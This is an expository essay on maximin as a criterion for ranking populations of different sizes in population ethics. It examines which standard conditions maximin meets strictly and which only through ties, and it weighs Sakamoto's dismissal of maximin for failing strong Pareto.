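# Maximin as a criterion for comparing populations: the conditions it meets and its failure of strong Pareto

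## Comparing populations: profiles, orderings and conditions

Maximin ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person in each, however everyone else fares. It is best known from debates about justice within a fixed society, where it is a simplified relative of the difference principle that John Rawls defended in 1971. It can also rank outcomes in which different numbers of people live. This use falls within population ethics, the part of moral philosophy and welfare economics that studies how good it is for more, fewer or different people to exist. As practical examples, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, mention spending on prenatal care and the design of aid to developing countries, both of which can change how many people there will be.

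When used to compare populations, maximin avoids two conclusions that many people find hard to accept and that, between them, count against the best-known rival rules. But it does not count some changes as improvements even though they help one person and hurt nobody. Largely for that reason, Sakamoto (2024) dismissed it in a few lines of *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*. To judge whether he was right, we first need to define some terms.

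### Profiles and the neutral level

A profile is a finite list of numbers, one for the lifetime welfare of each person who ever lives in an outcome. The profile (10, 10, 4) describes a world of three people, two of them doing well and one less well. Profiles can have any finite length, so a theory of population ethics has to rank (10, 10, 4) against (6, 6, 6, 6, 6) as well as against other three-person profiles.

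The list contains only welfare, an approach economists call welfarism. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, defend it by arguing that a theory that lets other things decide may recommend "empty gestures", changes that benefit no one and perhaps harm some people. Under welfarism, liberty and autonomy matter through what they contribute to people's lives, so Blackorby and Bossert want the numbers to reflect a broad notion of well-being.

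Blackorby and colleagues call it essential that the numbers cover whole lives, because otherwise a theory could give perverse advice about ending lives. Suppose the list recorded only how people are faring this year. If someone having a terrible year had the lowest number, her death would remove it from the list and raise the minimum. With lifetime figures, her entry stays on the list after she dies, and her death lowers it if the years she loses would have been good.

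The scale also needs a zero point. Blackorby and colleagues define a neutral life as one exactly as good, for the person who leads it, as a life without any experiences, and they follow convention in assigning it zero. A life above zero is worth living and a life below zero is not. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, uses nearly the same definition and points out that the neutral level will differ between theories of welfare. A hedonist, who counts only pleasure and pain, would consider a life of a few happy days worth living, but someone who thinks a good life needs certain objective goods might not. Arrhenius doubts that the problems of population ethics depend on exactly where the neutral level is.

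Zero is the welfare level of a certain kind of life, whereas people who never exist have no welfare level at all. Blackorby and colleagues hold that it makes no sense to say a person gains by coming into existence, since if that person had never existed, there would have been nobody to miss out. A world can still be better or worse for containing an extra person, but this is a judgment about the world, not about whether that person gained.

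### Comparing one person's level with another's

Finding the lowest welfare level in a population requires comparing people, for example by saying that Ann's 4 is less than Ben's 10. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, notes that maximin could not identify the worst-off without such comparisons. According to a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem given by Blackorby and Bossert, if welfare levels cannot be compared between people, no ordering can both treat people impartially and always count a gain for everyone as an improvement.

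Maximin needs only comparisons of levels, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes these (Ann is worse off than Ben) from comparisons of gains and losses (Ann gains twice what Ben loses) and comparisons with zero (Ann's life is worth living).

Maximin ranks the two-person profile (4, 5) above (1, 7), because its lowest level is 4 rather than 1. Total utilitarianism, which ranks profiles by the sum of welfare, gives the same ranking, since the sums are 9 and 8. Cubing every number leaves the order of the levels unchanged, and maximin still ranks the first profile higher, because 64 exceeds 1. But the sums are now 189 and 344, so total utilitarianism ranks the second profile higher. Anyone who adds up welfare must therefore believe that the sizes of the gaps between people are real quantities. Someone who accepts maximin can be agnostic about that,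 and needs the zero point only when a condition mentions lives worth living.

### Orderings

A social welfare ordering ranks all profiles by how good they are. Its basic relation is "at least as good as", written ≽. Sakamoto, like most writers on the subject, assumes that this relation is complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any profiles u and v, either u ≽ v or v ≽ u, or both. Transitivity means that if u ≽ v and v ≽ w, then u ≽ w.

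This relation defines two others. If u ≽ v but not v ≽ u, then u is better than v, written u ≻ v; this is the strict part of the ordering. If u ≽ v and v ≽ u, the two profiles are equally good, written u ∼ v; this is the indifferent part. Maximin is an ordering because every finite list of numbers has a lowest number, and the order on numbers is complete and transitive.

Completeness is the more debatable assumption, since some populations may be neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as one another. Arrhenius considers rejecting completeness to avoid the field's paradoxes, but doubts this solution because once people's welfare levels are comparable, a welfarist has little reason to call a population of superb lives incomparable with one of poor lives.

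### Anonymity and the two Pareto conditions

An ordering can rank profiles in strange ways, so theorists write down conditions that a sensible one should meet. The simplest is anonymity, which requires that rearranging the same levels among people makes no difference, so (2, 5, 9) and (9, 2, 5) are equally good.

The Pareto conditions concern efficiency, which economists understand as taking every gain that makes nobody worse off. Under weak Pareto, one profile is better than another if everyone is better off in it. For example, (3, 6, 10) is better than (2, 5, 9) because all three people gain. The condition does not apply if even one person is unaffected, as when a change benefits a million people and leaves one exactly where she was.

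Strong Pareto says that if no one is worse off and at least one person is better off, the new profile is better. So (2, 5, 12) must be better than (2, 5, 9), even though only the third person gains. The condition is attractive because someone has a reason to welcome the change and no one has a loss to complain of. But the gain in this example goes to the person who already had the most. Blackorby and colleagues accept strong Pareto but acknowledge that it can be criticised because such gains may increase inequality.

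Both Pareto conditions compare populations of the same size. They hold a group of people fixed and compare how each member fares in two outcomes, which is impossible for someone who exists in only one of them. Anonymity lets us apply them slightly more widely. For example, strong Pareto does not directly rank (9, 2, 5) against (3, 5, 9), because the first person is worse off in the second outcome. But anonymity makes (9, 2, 5) exactly as good as (2, 5, 9), and (3, 5, 9) is better than (2, 5, 9) by strong Pareto. By transitivity, (3, 5, 9) is also better than (9, 2, 5). The same reasoning applies when the two populations consist of three different people each. It does not apply to populations of different sizes, such as (2, 5, 9) and (2, 5, 9, 7), which an ordering could rank in almost any way while meeting both Pareto conditions.

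### The repugnant and sadistic conclusions

The best-known conditions for lists of different lengths are prohibitions, which Sakamoto introduces with two short examples. The first compares ten people at level 10, which he describes as a decent quality of life, with 101 different people at level 1, who barely survive in poverty. Total utilitarianism ranks the poor population higher because its utilities sum to 101, compared with 100 for the other.

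Such a ranking is one instance of the repugnant conclusion, which the philosopher Derek Parfit formulated in 1984. His original statement, reproduced in *Repugnant Conclusion* (Arrhenius 2013), is that for any possible population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there must be some much larger population that would be better, even though its members have lives "barely worth living". Total utilitarianism implies this because any number of people greater than nh/e at a tiny positive level e has a larger total than n people at a high level h. For example, it takes at least 10,001 people at level 0.01 to exceed the total of Sakamoto's ten people.

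Twenty-nine economists and philosophers argued in a 2021 article in *Utilitas* that a theory can be adequate without avoiding the repugnant conclusion, as the post *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary* reports. If they are right, maximin's avoidance of that conclusion is a weaker reason to accept it than it seems.

Average utilitarianism, which divides the sum by the number of people, handles the first example easily, since the averages are 10 and 1. Sakamoto's second example is directed against this rule. It starts with the same ten people at level 10 and adds either 100 people at level 1, whose lives are worth living, or one person at level −1, whose life is not. Adding the hundred lowers the average to about 1.8, while adding the one lowers it only to 9, so average utilitarianism ranks adding the bad life above adding the hundred modestly good ones. The sadistic conclusion,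 a name Arrhenius coined, is that it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare, when nobody already there is affected.

The example compares adding a hundred people with adding one, but average utilitarianism also fails the condition when the sizes of the added groups differ by at most one. If two people at 0.1 join the original ten, the average is 8.35; if one person at −0.1 joins instead, it is about 9.08. Sakamoto grants that some people will find it too strong to require that adding many barely good lives is never worse than adding one slightly bad life. But he notes that his main results would still hold if the condition applied only to added groups whose sizes differ by at most one.

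Rules that compromise between total and average welfare have a similar problem. Arrhenius introduced the sadistic conclusion with an example about a rule proposed by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, which multiplies average welfare by a factor that grows more and more slowly as the population grows. On one setting of Ng's formula, a world of one person at 100 has a value of about 92 after adding two people at 1, and about 94 after adding one person at −1. The factor's slow growth allows Ng's rule to avoid the repugnant conclusion, but it also makes the two good lives count for so little.

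### "At least as good" and "better"

Both conclusions are claims that one population is better than another. To avoid the sadistic conclusion, an ordering must never rank adding people with negative welfare above adding people with positive welfare. Because the ordering is complete, this means always ranking the second addition at least as high as the first. Sakamoto writes the condition in this form: for any starting profile u, any profile v of positive levels and any profile s of negative levels, (u, v) ≽ (u, s).

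Yet when he first explains the idea in words, he writes that adding people with positive welfare should be "socially better". The formal condition is weaker because it allows ties. An ordering that ranked the two additions as equally good would meet it, but would hardly satisfy someone who thinks that creating happy people is plainly preferable to creating miserable ones.

The condition against the repugnant conclusion has the same form. It requires that, for some profile of positive levels and some small positive level ε, the profile is at least as good as any number of people at ε, so a tie is again enough.

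Conditions that require only that one profile be at least as good as another cannot exclude the ordering on which all profiles are equally good. This ordering is complete and transitive, meets anonymity, and avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion because it never ranks one profile above another. It is also worthless as a guide to value. Weak Pareto excludes it by requiring, for example, that (3, 6, 10) be strictly better than (2, 5, 9).

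Strong Pareto has two requirements, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states separately. If no one is worse off, the new profile must be at least as good, and if someone is also better off, it must be better. Maximin meets the first requirement, because the lowest level cannot fall if no one's level falls. It fails the second. For example, it ranks (2, 5, 9) and (2, 5, 12) as equally good because they have the same lowest level, even though the third person is better off in (2, 5, 12) and no one is worse off.

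### Sakamoto's remark

Near the end of his paper, Sakamoto proves that no ordering can meet all of six conditions, including strong Pareto. He then observes that the impossibility disappears if strong Pareto is replaced with weak Pareto, and that maximin meets all the other conditions. Maximin does not seem acceptable to him, because it violates strong Pareto and "only barely satisfies various weak requirements", and he judges that examining it is "not a fruitful task".

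Others had already noticed part of what he sets aside. Cato and Harada (2023), in *A simple impossibility theorem in population ethics*, treat it as known that maximin avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion, and cite several earlier works. Arrhenius, who had made the observation in 2000, also rejected maximin, but for a different reason. Under maximin, no benefit to people with good lives, however large and however many share it, can make up for the presence of one person with slightly negative welfare. This is an objection to giving the worst-off absolute priority, so it would apply equally to a rule that gave them the same priority and met strong Pareto.

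Sakamoto dismisses maximin for two reasons. The first, expressed by the word "barely", concerns ties. Whether it is fair depends on which conditions maximin meets by ranking one profile above another and which it meets only by ranking them as equal. The second is that maximin violates strong Pareto, which it does. Sakamoto leaves open whether this is reason enough to discard an ordering that meets every other condition of the theorem, or whether strong Pareto is more demanding than efficiency requires.

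## How maximin ranks populations of different sizes

When the number of people is fixed, there is only one maximin criterion. When the number varies, several different orderings can be called maximin, and they differ in whether extra people matter. Sakamoto refers to "the maximin criterion" as though there were only one.

### From equal sizes to any size

Maximin ranks a profile u at least as high as a profile v of the same length exactly when min(u) ≥ min(v), where min(u) and min(v) are the lowest levels in each profile. Zuber (2018), in *Population-adjusted egalitarianism*, calls any ordering of all profiles "maximin" if it ranks profiles of the same length by this rule. Such an ordering could still rank a population of two people against a population of three in many different ways.

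The simplest option is plain maximin, which applies the same rule to every pair of profiles, whatever their lengths, by comparing only their lowest levels. *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics* (Asheim and Zuber, 2018) represents it by a value function that depends on the lowest level alone. In the following five comparisons, plain maximin agrees with average utilitarianism twice and never with total utilitarianism.

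| First profile | Second profile | Lowest levels | Better by plain maximin | Better by total | Better by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 9) | (4, 50, 50) | 5 and 4 | first | second | second |
| (5) | (5, 5, 5) | 5 and 5 | equally good | second | equally good |
| (6) | (5, 5, 5) | 6 and 5 | first | second | first |
| (5, 5, 5) | (5, 80) | 5 and 5 | equally good | second | second |
| (−2) | (−3, 40, 40) | −2 and −3 | first | second | second |

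Under plain maximin, every profile is exactly as good as a single person at its lowest level. One person at 5 is therefore as good as three or three billion people at 5, and (4, 50, 50) is as good as (4).

Ignoring population size makes sense for some purposes. Fleurbaey and Tadenuma (2009), in *Universal Social Orderings*, point out that it would be strange to consider the people of Luxembourg less well off than the people of China just because there are fewer of them. They make this precise with replication indifference, a condition they take from the economist Amartya Sen. Under this condition, copying a whole profile any number of times leaves it equally good, so (5, 9) ties with (5, 9, 5, 9).

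Anyone who accepts this condition, and accepts maximin for populations of equal size, must accept plain maximin. For example, three copies of (5, 9) and two copies of (4, 50, 50) each contain six people. Their lowest levels are still 5 and 4, so maximin ranks the copies of (5, 9) higher. Since copying doesn't change the value of either profile, (5, 9) is better than (4, 50, 50). The same method works for any two profiles.

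But the Luxembourg example compares how well off people are in two existing countries. Fleurbaey and Tadenuma accept that a definite preference about population size is defensible when we ask how large the world's population should be. The example therefore gives plain maximin less support in population ethics, which is largely about that question.

### What one more person changes

Under maximin, adding a person to a population never makes it better. Suppose that one person with welfare c joins a population with welfare profile u. The new lowest level is the smaller of c and min(u), so the new profile is exactly as good as the old one if c is at least min(u), and worse if c is below it.

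A critical level of a profile u is a number c for which (u, c) ∼ u, so that adding one person at c, with no one else affected, leaves the profile equally good. For total utilitarianism, the critical level of the profile (10, 10, 4) is 0, because only a life at zero leaves the sum unchanged. For average utilitarianism it is 8, the average of the three levels. For plain maximin, every level from the minimum upward is critical, including 4, 5, 17 and 1,000.

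An ordering that meets strong Pareto has at most one critical level for any profile. If 5 and 17 were both critical levels of (10, 10, 4), then (10, 10, 4, 5) and (10, 10, 4, 17) would each be as good as the original profile, and by transitivity as good as each other. But strong Pareto ranks the profile with 17 higher. Total and average utilitarianism meet strong Pareto, so they have only one critical level for each profile. Maximin has a range of them because gains above the minimum don't affect its ranking, which is also why it fails strong Pareto.

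Adding someone below the minimum widens the range and makes the profile worse under maximin. For example, adding a person at 6 to (10) makes the profile worse, but adding a second person at 6 changes nothing because the minimum is already 6. It may seem odd that only the first life at 6 affects the ranking.

However, Sakamoto proves that a similar pattern arises in every ordering that avoids the sadistic conclusion and meets extended continuity, the condition that small changes in welfare never cause a jump in the ranking, even between populations of different sizes. Under such an ordering, once a profile includes one person at zero, adding more people at zero leaves it equally good. To avoid the sadistic conclusion, adding people slightly above zero must never be worse than adding people slightly below zero, however many there are in each group. As the welfare of both groups approaches zero,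 continuity then requires that adding one person be exactly as good as adding a thousand. Under plain maximin, the same pattern holds at every welfare level.

Sakamoto's own condition, weak existence of critical levels, requires only that at least one profile have at least one critical level. He describes it as a requirement of minimal comparability between populations of different sizes and thinks we should not abandon it. Plain maximin meets the condition because under it every profile has infinitely many critical levels.

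### No single level works for every profile

Some theories use the same critical level for all profiles. In the simplest version of critical-level utilitarianism, an approach that Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed in 1984, each person contributes her welfare minus a fixed level c. A fixed level also makes it easy to compare populations of different sizes, because we can add imaginary people at c to the smaller population until the sizes match. If c is 1, we can compare (10) with (6, 6) by comparing (10, 1) with (6, 6).

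Maximin cannot be combined with a fixed critical level. Suppose that the level were 1. We would then have

(10) ∼ (10, 1) ∼ (5, 1) ∼ (5).

The first and last ties hold because adding a person at 1 is supposed to make no difference. The middle tie holds because both profiles have two people and a lowest level of 1. By transitivity, (10) and (5) are equally good. But weak Pareto and maximin both rank (10) above (5), because its only person is better off.

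The same reasoning applies to any proposed level c, not only 1. For any two numbers a and b with a > b ≥ c, it implies that (a) and (b) are equally good. The argument uses maximin only to compare populations of equal size, so it rules out a fixed critical level for every ordering that Zuber counts as maximin, including those that give some weight to population size.

Plain maximin avoids the contradiction by breaking the first tie. It ranks (10) above (10, 1), because 1 is below the minimum of (10) and so is not one of its critical levels. Leximin, which compares the second worst-off when the worst-off are equally badly off, instead breaks the middle tie by ranking (10, 1) above (5, 1). It can therefore have a fixed critical level, as it does in one of the families of orderings that Fleurbaey and Tadenuma study. Any ordering that meets strong Pareto must also rank (10, 1) above (5, 1), since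 the first person is better off in (10, 1) and the second is equally well off in both.

### Bossert's characterization

Bossert (1990), in *Maximin welfare orderings with variable population size*, characterized an ordering based on maximin, proving that it alone meets a given list of axioms. The list consists of several well-established properties for fixed populations and one axiom about adding a person to a society. Zuber describes the ordering as ranking any population below a single person if the population's worst-off member is worse off than that person. It therefore ranks ten billion people at a welfare level of 9.9 below one person at 10, which Zuber considers a serious drawback.

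An axiom about adding one person can settle comparisons between populations of any size because we can apply it repeatedly. Suppose, for example, that adding someone at the current minimum leaves a profile equally good. Then (5) is as good as (5, 5), which is as good as (5, 5, 5), and so on. If we also accept maximin for populations of equal size, then (4, 50, 50) is as good as (4, 4, 4), which is as good as (4). In the same way, (5, 9) is as good as (5). Every comparison therefore reduces to one between populations of one person, and the ordering is plain maximin.

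In this example, the priority of the worst-off comes from the conditions on fixed populations, and the indifference to numbers comes from the requirement about the extra person. Someone could accept the priority without the indifference if they think, for instance, that when everyone has a good life, one more person with an equally good life makes the world better.

### Orderings that give some weight to numbers

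Zuber examines what follows from a weaker requirement, that every profile have at least one critical level that is zero or higher. He proves that a maximin ordering meeting this requirement depends on only two facts about a profile, its size and its lowest level. If n(u) is the number of people in u, there is a function V such that

u ≽ v if and only if V(n(u), min(u)) ≥ V(n(v), min(v)).

V rises with the lowest level. For a given lowest level, V never falls as the population grows, and if that level is negative, population size does not affect V.

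Maximin ranks populations of the same size by their lowest level, so (4, 50, 50) and (4, 4, 4) are equally good. Any population is likewise as good as one of the same size in which everyone is at its lowest level, so only size and lowest level can affect how populations of different sizes are ranked. The requirement about critical levels then limits how size can affect the ranking.

Suppose everyone in a population is at 5, and let b be one of its critical levels. If b is 5 or more, adding a person at b leaves the minimum at 5, so the enlarged population is as good as one of the same size with everyone at 5. Adding a person at 5 therefore makes no difference. If b is below 5, adding a person at b makes no difference by definition, and adding her at 5 would be better because the minimum would be higher. So adding a person at 5 is not a loss in either case. But if everyone is at −5, any critical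 level of zero or higher is above the minimum, so adding a person at −5 makes no difference.

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *Population ethics and the existence of value functions*, had earlier corrected a more general theorem of this kind. It concerns pairs of a population's size and its representative utility, which is the level that, if everyone had it, would leave the outcome equally good. Continuity within each population size, together with weak Pareto, is enough to give an ordering of these pairs. But they found that representing this ordering by a numerical function such as V requires a stronger continuity condition; extended continuity is one.

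Several familiar orderings fit this two-step form. Total and average utilitarianism both take the average as representative utility, but total utilitarianism multiplies it by the number of people, while average utilitarianism uses it unchanged. Maximin takes the minimum as representative utility. Plain maximin uses it unchanged, so in this respect it is the counterpart of average utilitarianism. Zuber accordingly distinguishes an "average egalitarian" from a "total egalitarian" view. He proposes a class of orderings that multiply a positive minimum by a weight that can grow with population size.

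Weighting by size requires more information about welfare than plain maximin does. Suppose a weighted ordering ranks (10) and (6, 6) as equally good. If only comparisons of levels are meaningful, we can relabel 10 as 12 and keep 6 the same without changing who is better off than whom. The ranking should then stay the same, so (12) is also as good as (6, 6), and hence as good as (10), which contradicts maximin's ranking of (12) above (10).

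The same argument rules out any tie between populations with different minimums. If every profile must have a critical level, then adding a person at the current minimum never makes a difference, which leaves only plain maximin. So among the maximin orderings that have a critical level for every profile, only plain maximin requires just comparisons of levels. Zuber's weights also require ratios of welfare levels, and therefore a meaningful zero. Plain maximin has an advantage here for anyone who doubts that such ratios exist, though this does not show that the number of people is morally irrelevant.

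If we do not require critical levels, much stranger orderings count as maximin. One always ranks a larger population above a smaller one and uses maximin only to compare populations of the same size, so it ranks two people at −1,000 above one person at 1,000. This ordering is complete and transitive, and it depends only on size and lowest level. But it has no critical levels, because adding a person is always an improvement, however terrible her life is.

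Sakamoto uses a similar ordering to show that his impossibility result depends on critical levels. His ordering always ranks a smaller population above a larger one, and it ranks populations of equal size by the sum of their transformed welfare levels. It meets anonymity, strong Pareto and extended continuity, yet he considers it plainly unacceptable. Requiring at least one profile to have a critical level excludes both orderings, because neither ever ranks populations of different sizes as equally good.

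## Which standard conditions maximin meets, and which it meets only through ties

Plain maximin meets nearly all the conditions that Sakamoto considers. To judge whether it meets them only "barely", we need to separate the cases where it gives a strict ranking from those where it gives only a tie. A strict ranking shows that the ordering is sensitive to what the condition is about, whereas a tie may only reflect a lack of sensitivity.

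### Conditions that call for a tie or a strict ranking

A few conditions can be met only through ties. Anonymity requires rearrangements of the same levels to tie, and under maximin they do, because rearranging a list doesn't change its lowest number. Weak existence of critical levels requires some profile to tie with the same profile plus one more person, as (5) and (5, 5) do under maximin. These ties don't count against maximin, since every ordering that meets the conditions has similar ones.

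Maximin meets weak Pareto, which requires ranking u strictly above v whenever everyone is better off in u than in v. In any such case, let Ann be the worst-off person in u. Her level in u is higher than her level in v, which is at least as high as the lowest level in v. So min(u) > min(v), and maximin ranks u higher.

Some of Sakamoto's theorems use a weaker condition called minimal increasing. It requires only that when everyone in a population has the same level, raising them all to a higher common level is an improvement, so (6, 6, 6) is better than (5, 5, 5). Any ordering that meets weak Pareto also meets this condition.

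Asheim and Zuber use another strict condition, restricted dominance, which does not follow from weak Pareto. It requires that if everyone is at the same level and one person falls below it, the profile becomes worse. Maximin meets this condition because the person who loses becomes the worst-off, so (5, 5, 3) ranks below (5, 5, 5). If she had gained instead, (5, 5, 7) would have tied with (5, 5, 5), contrary to strong Pareto.

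### Transfers and equality

Pigou-Dalton transfer is the standard condition on inequality. Suppose some welfare moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one, the giver stays at least as well off as the receiver, and nobody else is affected. The condition requires the new profile to be at least as good as the old one.

Maximin always meets this condition. After the transfer, the giver is still at least as well off as the receiver, so both are above the receiver's old level. No one else's level has changed, so the lowest level cannot have fallen. It rises only if the receiver was the only person at the lowest level before the transfer.

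In (1, 4, 10), for example, moving two units from the third person to the second gives (1, 6, 8). The lowest level is still 1, so the profiles tie. Moving the same two units to the first person instead gives (3, 4, 8), which maximin ranks higher. But a transfer to someone at the lowest level can also produce a tie. In (1, 1, 10), moving two units from the third person to the first gives (3, 1, 8), which ties with the original because the second person is still at 1.

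Maximin is indifferent to most transfers from rich to poor, which may be surprising for an ordering known for its concern with equality. If Pigou-Dalton transfer required every such transfer to be an improvement, maximin would fail it. So would total utilitarianism, which ranks (1, 4, 10), (1, 6, 8) and (3, 4, 8) as equally good because each adds up to 15. Asheim and Zuber nevertheless count utilitarianism among the orderings that meet the condition. Maximin therefore relies on ties less than utilitarianism does to meet it.

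Minimal equity, a weaker condition, requires only that giving everyone the average level be at least as good as the original distribution. It follows from Pigou-Dalton transfer because a series of transfers can always produce complete equality, as in the sequence (1, 4, 10), (5, 4, 6), (5, 5, 5). Maximin ranks the equal distribution strictly higher whenever the original was unequal, because the average of unequal levels is higher than the lowest. Total utilitarianism again ranks the two distributions as equally good.

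### Small changes and copies

Extended continuity requires that small changes in welfare never cause a jump in the ranking. If each profile in a sequence of m-person profiles is at least as good as a fixed profile u, and the sequence converges to a profile v, then v must also be at least as good as u. The same must hold with "at most as good" in place of "at least as good". The population size m may differ from the size of u. Asheim and Zuber defend the condition on the grounds that small mistakes in measuring welfare should not radically change our assessment.

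Maximin satisfies continuity because the lowest welfare level never changes by more than the largest change in any person's welfare. For example, if nobody's welfare changes by more than 0.01, the minimum doesn't either.

Maximin also relies on ties to satisfy continuity. The profiles (2, 2), (1.5, 2), (1.1, 2), (1.01, 2) and so on approach (1, 2). Maximin ranks each of them above (1, 9) because its lowest level is higher than 1. Continuity therefore requires (1, 2) to be at least as good as (1, 9). Maximin ranks the two as equal, while leximin ranks (1, 9) higher and so violates continuity. Any ordering that always ranks the profile with the higher lowest level above the other needs ties of this kind to be continuous.

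Continuity does not limit how much difference one more person can make. Under maximin, if someone at 0 joins a million people at 100, the enlarged population is exactly as good as one person at 0. Continuity allows this large drop because it comes from adding a person rather than from slightly changing anyone's welfare.

In Zuber's version, replication invariance requires the ranking of two profiles of the same size to stay the same when we copy both the same number of times. For example, an ordering that ranks (1, 1) above (0, 2) must also rank (1, 1, 1, 1) above (0, 0, 2, 2). Copying a profile doesn't change its lowest level, so maximin ranks the copied profiles exactly as it ranks the originals, and so it meets the condition. Replication invariance is weaker than replication indifference, which requires a profile to be exactly as good as the larger profile made by copying it.

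But it isn't obvious that an ordering should meet replication invariance. Asheim and Zuber prove that, within a broad family of orderings, those that meet it must violate one of two modest principles about trading off gains and losses. Maximin violates minimal aggregation, the principle that for at least one population size, a small enough loss for one person is acceptable if everyone else gains enough. Under maximin, no gain to others can make up for even the smallest loss to the worst-off person. Asheim and Zuber conclude that we should give up replication invariance.

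### The repugnant and sadistic conclusions

Maximin avoids the repugnant conclusion. It ranks one person at 10 strictly above any number of people at 1, and it does the same for any population whose members are all above 1.

Zuber shows that variants of maximin that give some weight to population size avoid the repugnant conclusion only if the weights never exceed some ceiling. If the weight were the number of people, these variants would rank populations in which everyone has the same positive level of wellbeing just as total utilitarianism does. Plain maximin avoids this problem because it gives every population size the same weight.

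For the sadistic conclusion, however, the result depends on who already exists. Zuber's proof for maximin orderings has two cases.

Suppose everyone in the original population is better off than the worst-off person in the group with negative welfare. Adding that group lowers the minimum to that person's level, while adding the group with positive welfare keeps the minimum above that level. Maximin therefore ranks adding the positive group strictly higher. For example, if the original population is (10), adding a person at 5 gives a minimum of 5, while adding a person at −1 gives a minimum of −1.

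If the original population already contains someone at −3, the minimum stays at −3 whether we add a person at 5 or a person at −1, so maximin ranks the two additions equally. The same holds for larger additions. Under maximin, adding a million people at 100 is exactly as good as adding a million people at −2. Maximin never ranks the miserable addition higher, so it meets Sakamoto's formal condition, but it fails his stronger informal wording, which rules out ties.

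These ties arise only if someone already has a life that is not worth living, so they are rare in the small, happy populations of thought experiments but would probably be the norm in practice. A profile covers everyone who ever lives, so it includes the worst life in history, which is presumably far below zero. Maximin is indifferent between creating an excellent life and creating any other life that is no worse than that one.

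Choosing a different maximin ordering does not avoid this problem. Asheim and Zuber consider a related condition, weak non-sadism. It requires that, for some negative welfare level and some number of people, adding that many people at that level is never better than adding people with positive welfare. They show that no ordering that uses maximin for populations of equal size can both meet this condition and count every added life below zero as making things worse.

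Suppose, for example, that adding one person at −1 is never better than adding people at 5. Then (−3, 5, 5) is at least as good as (−3, −1). Maximin ranks (−3, 5, 5) as equal to (−3, −3, −3), and (−3, −1) as equal to (−3, −3). So (−3, −3, −3) is at least as good as (−3, −3), which means that adding another life at −3 does not make things worse.

### The weak repugnant and weak sadistic conclusions

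Some theories avoid the repugnant conclusion only narrowly. One example is the version of critical-level utilitarianism in which each person contributes her welfare minus 1. People at 0.5 contribute −0.5 each, so no number of them can outweigh a population of good lives. But people at 2 contribute 1 each, so 99,001 of them outweigh a thousand people at 100, who contribute 99,000 in total.

This is an instance of the weak repugnant conclusion, which Sakamoto credits to the philosopher Hilary Greaves. The conclusion is that, for some positive level c, any population of lives worth living, however good, would be worse than a large enough population at c. It is called weak because it claims less than the original conclusion, which makes it harder to avoid. To avoid the original, an ordering needs a population that no number of people at one small positive level can outweigh, whereas to avoid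 the weak version it needs such a population for every positive level. Sakamoto acknowledges that the weak conclusion is troubling only if c is low, since it isn't strange that enough very happy lives could outweigh any other population.

Maximin also avoids this conclusion by a strict ranking. For any c, it ranks a single person at c + 1 above any number of people at c.

Sakamoto also strengthens the condition against the sadistic conclusion to rule out the weak sadistic conclusion, which is that adding one group to a population can be better than adding another group that the ordering ranks higher on its own. Average utilitarianism implies this even when nobody has negative welfare. It ranks (6) above (5, 5, 5), but if someone at 0 is already there, it ranks adding the three people above adding the one, since the average is then 3.75 rather than 3.

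Adding the same people to two groups never reverses maximin's ranking of them, but it can produce a tie. If the lowest level in one group is higher than in another, the first group's minimum will still be at least as high after the addition. For example, maximin ranks (6) above (5, 5, 5), but if we add a person at 0 to each, both minimums are 0 and the groups tie.

A stronger version of the condition requires the addition to preserve the ranking of the two groups, so that ties remain ties and strict rankings remain strict. Sakamoto shows that this version is equivalent to utility independence. Maximin preserves ties, since two groups with the same lowest level have the same effect on any population, but it does not always preserve strict rankings.

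Other writers use both names differently. *Population axiology and the possibility of a fourth category of absolute value* (Gustafsson 2020) uses "weak sadistic conclusion" for the claim that any population of bad lives is not worse than some population of good lives. Maximin avoids this conclusion without relying on ties, because a population of good lives has a positive minimum and a population of bad lives has a negative one.

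As Cato and Harada define it, the weak repugnant conclusion holds if there is some existing population to which adding enough people with barely good lives is always better than adding people with excellent lives. Maximin avoids it, though sometimes only through a tie. If the existing population includes someone at −3, adding a million people at 1 is exactly as good as adding a million people at 100.

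Cato and Harada prove that any ordering that meets two conditions implies either the sadistic conclusion or their weak repugnant conclusion. One condition is the same as minimal increasing. The other, the limit property, requires that a slight advantage for the members of a large enough added group outweigh any disadvantage for the original people. Most orderings have this property, but maximin does not. If the original person is at −10 rather than 0, no number of slightly happier newcomers can make up for it. The theorem doesn't apply to maximin because under maximin numbers can't outweigh the worst-off, not because maximin produces ties.

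### Adding a person at zero

Maximin fails only one condition of Sakamoto's first impossibility theorem, and that condition also concerns the worst-off. He calls it monotonicity for the addition of zero well-being. Suppose everyone in a population has a life worth living, and one person at zero joins them. The condition requires that a large enough improvement in the original people's lives would make the new situation at least as good as the old one.

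The theorem shows that no ordering can meet this condition, minimal equity, minimal increasing, and extended continuity while avoiding the repugnant and sadistic conclusions. The proof starts with ten people at level 10. By the condition about zero, some improvement in their levels would compensate for adding a person at zero. Suppose raising all ten to 1,000 is enough.

1. Continuity and avoidance of the sadistic conclusion together imply that, once one person at zero is there, more people at zero make no difference. So we can add another 999,989 of them, for a total of a million people.
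2. The million people have a total welfare of 10,000, or 0.01 each on average. By minimal equity, a million people at 0.01 are at least as good.
3. By minimal increasing, a million people at 0.02 are better still.

By transitivity, a million people at 0.02 are better than the original ten at 10. This leads to the repugnant conclusion, because we could have started with any population of good lives and brought the average as close to zero as we liked by adding more people at zero.

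The argument's first step fails under maximin, because the lowest welfare level is 10 among the original ten people and 0 in the new population, however much the ten gain. The later steps all hold under maximin.

Sakamoto calls the condition about zero non-standard and grants that egalitarians would not find it attractive, since it lets large enough gains for people who are already well off make up for the presence of someone far below them. Supporters of maximin would presumably not regret that maximin fails it. Still, by the theorem, every ordering that meets the other five conditions fails this one for some population of good lives, and Sakamoto finds the consequences hard to accept.

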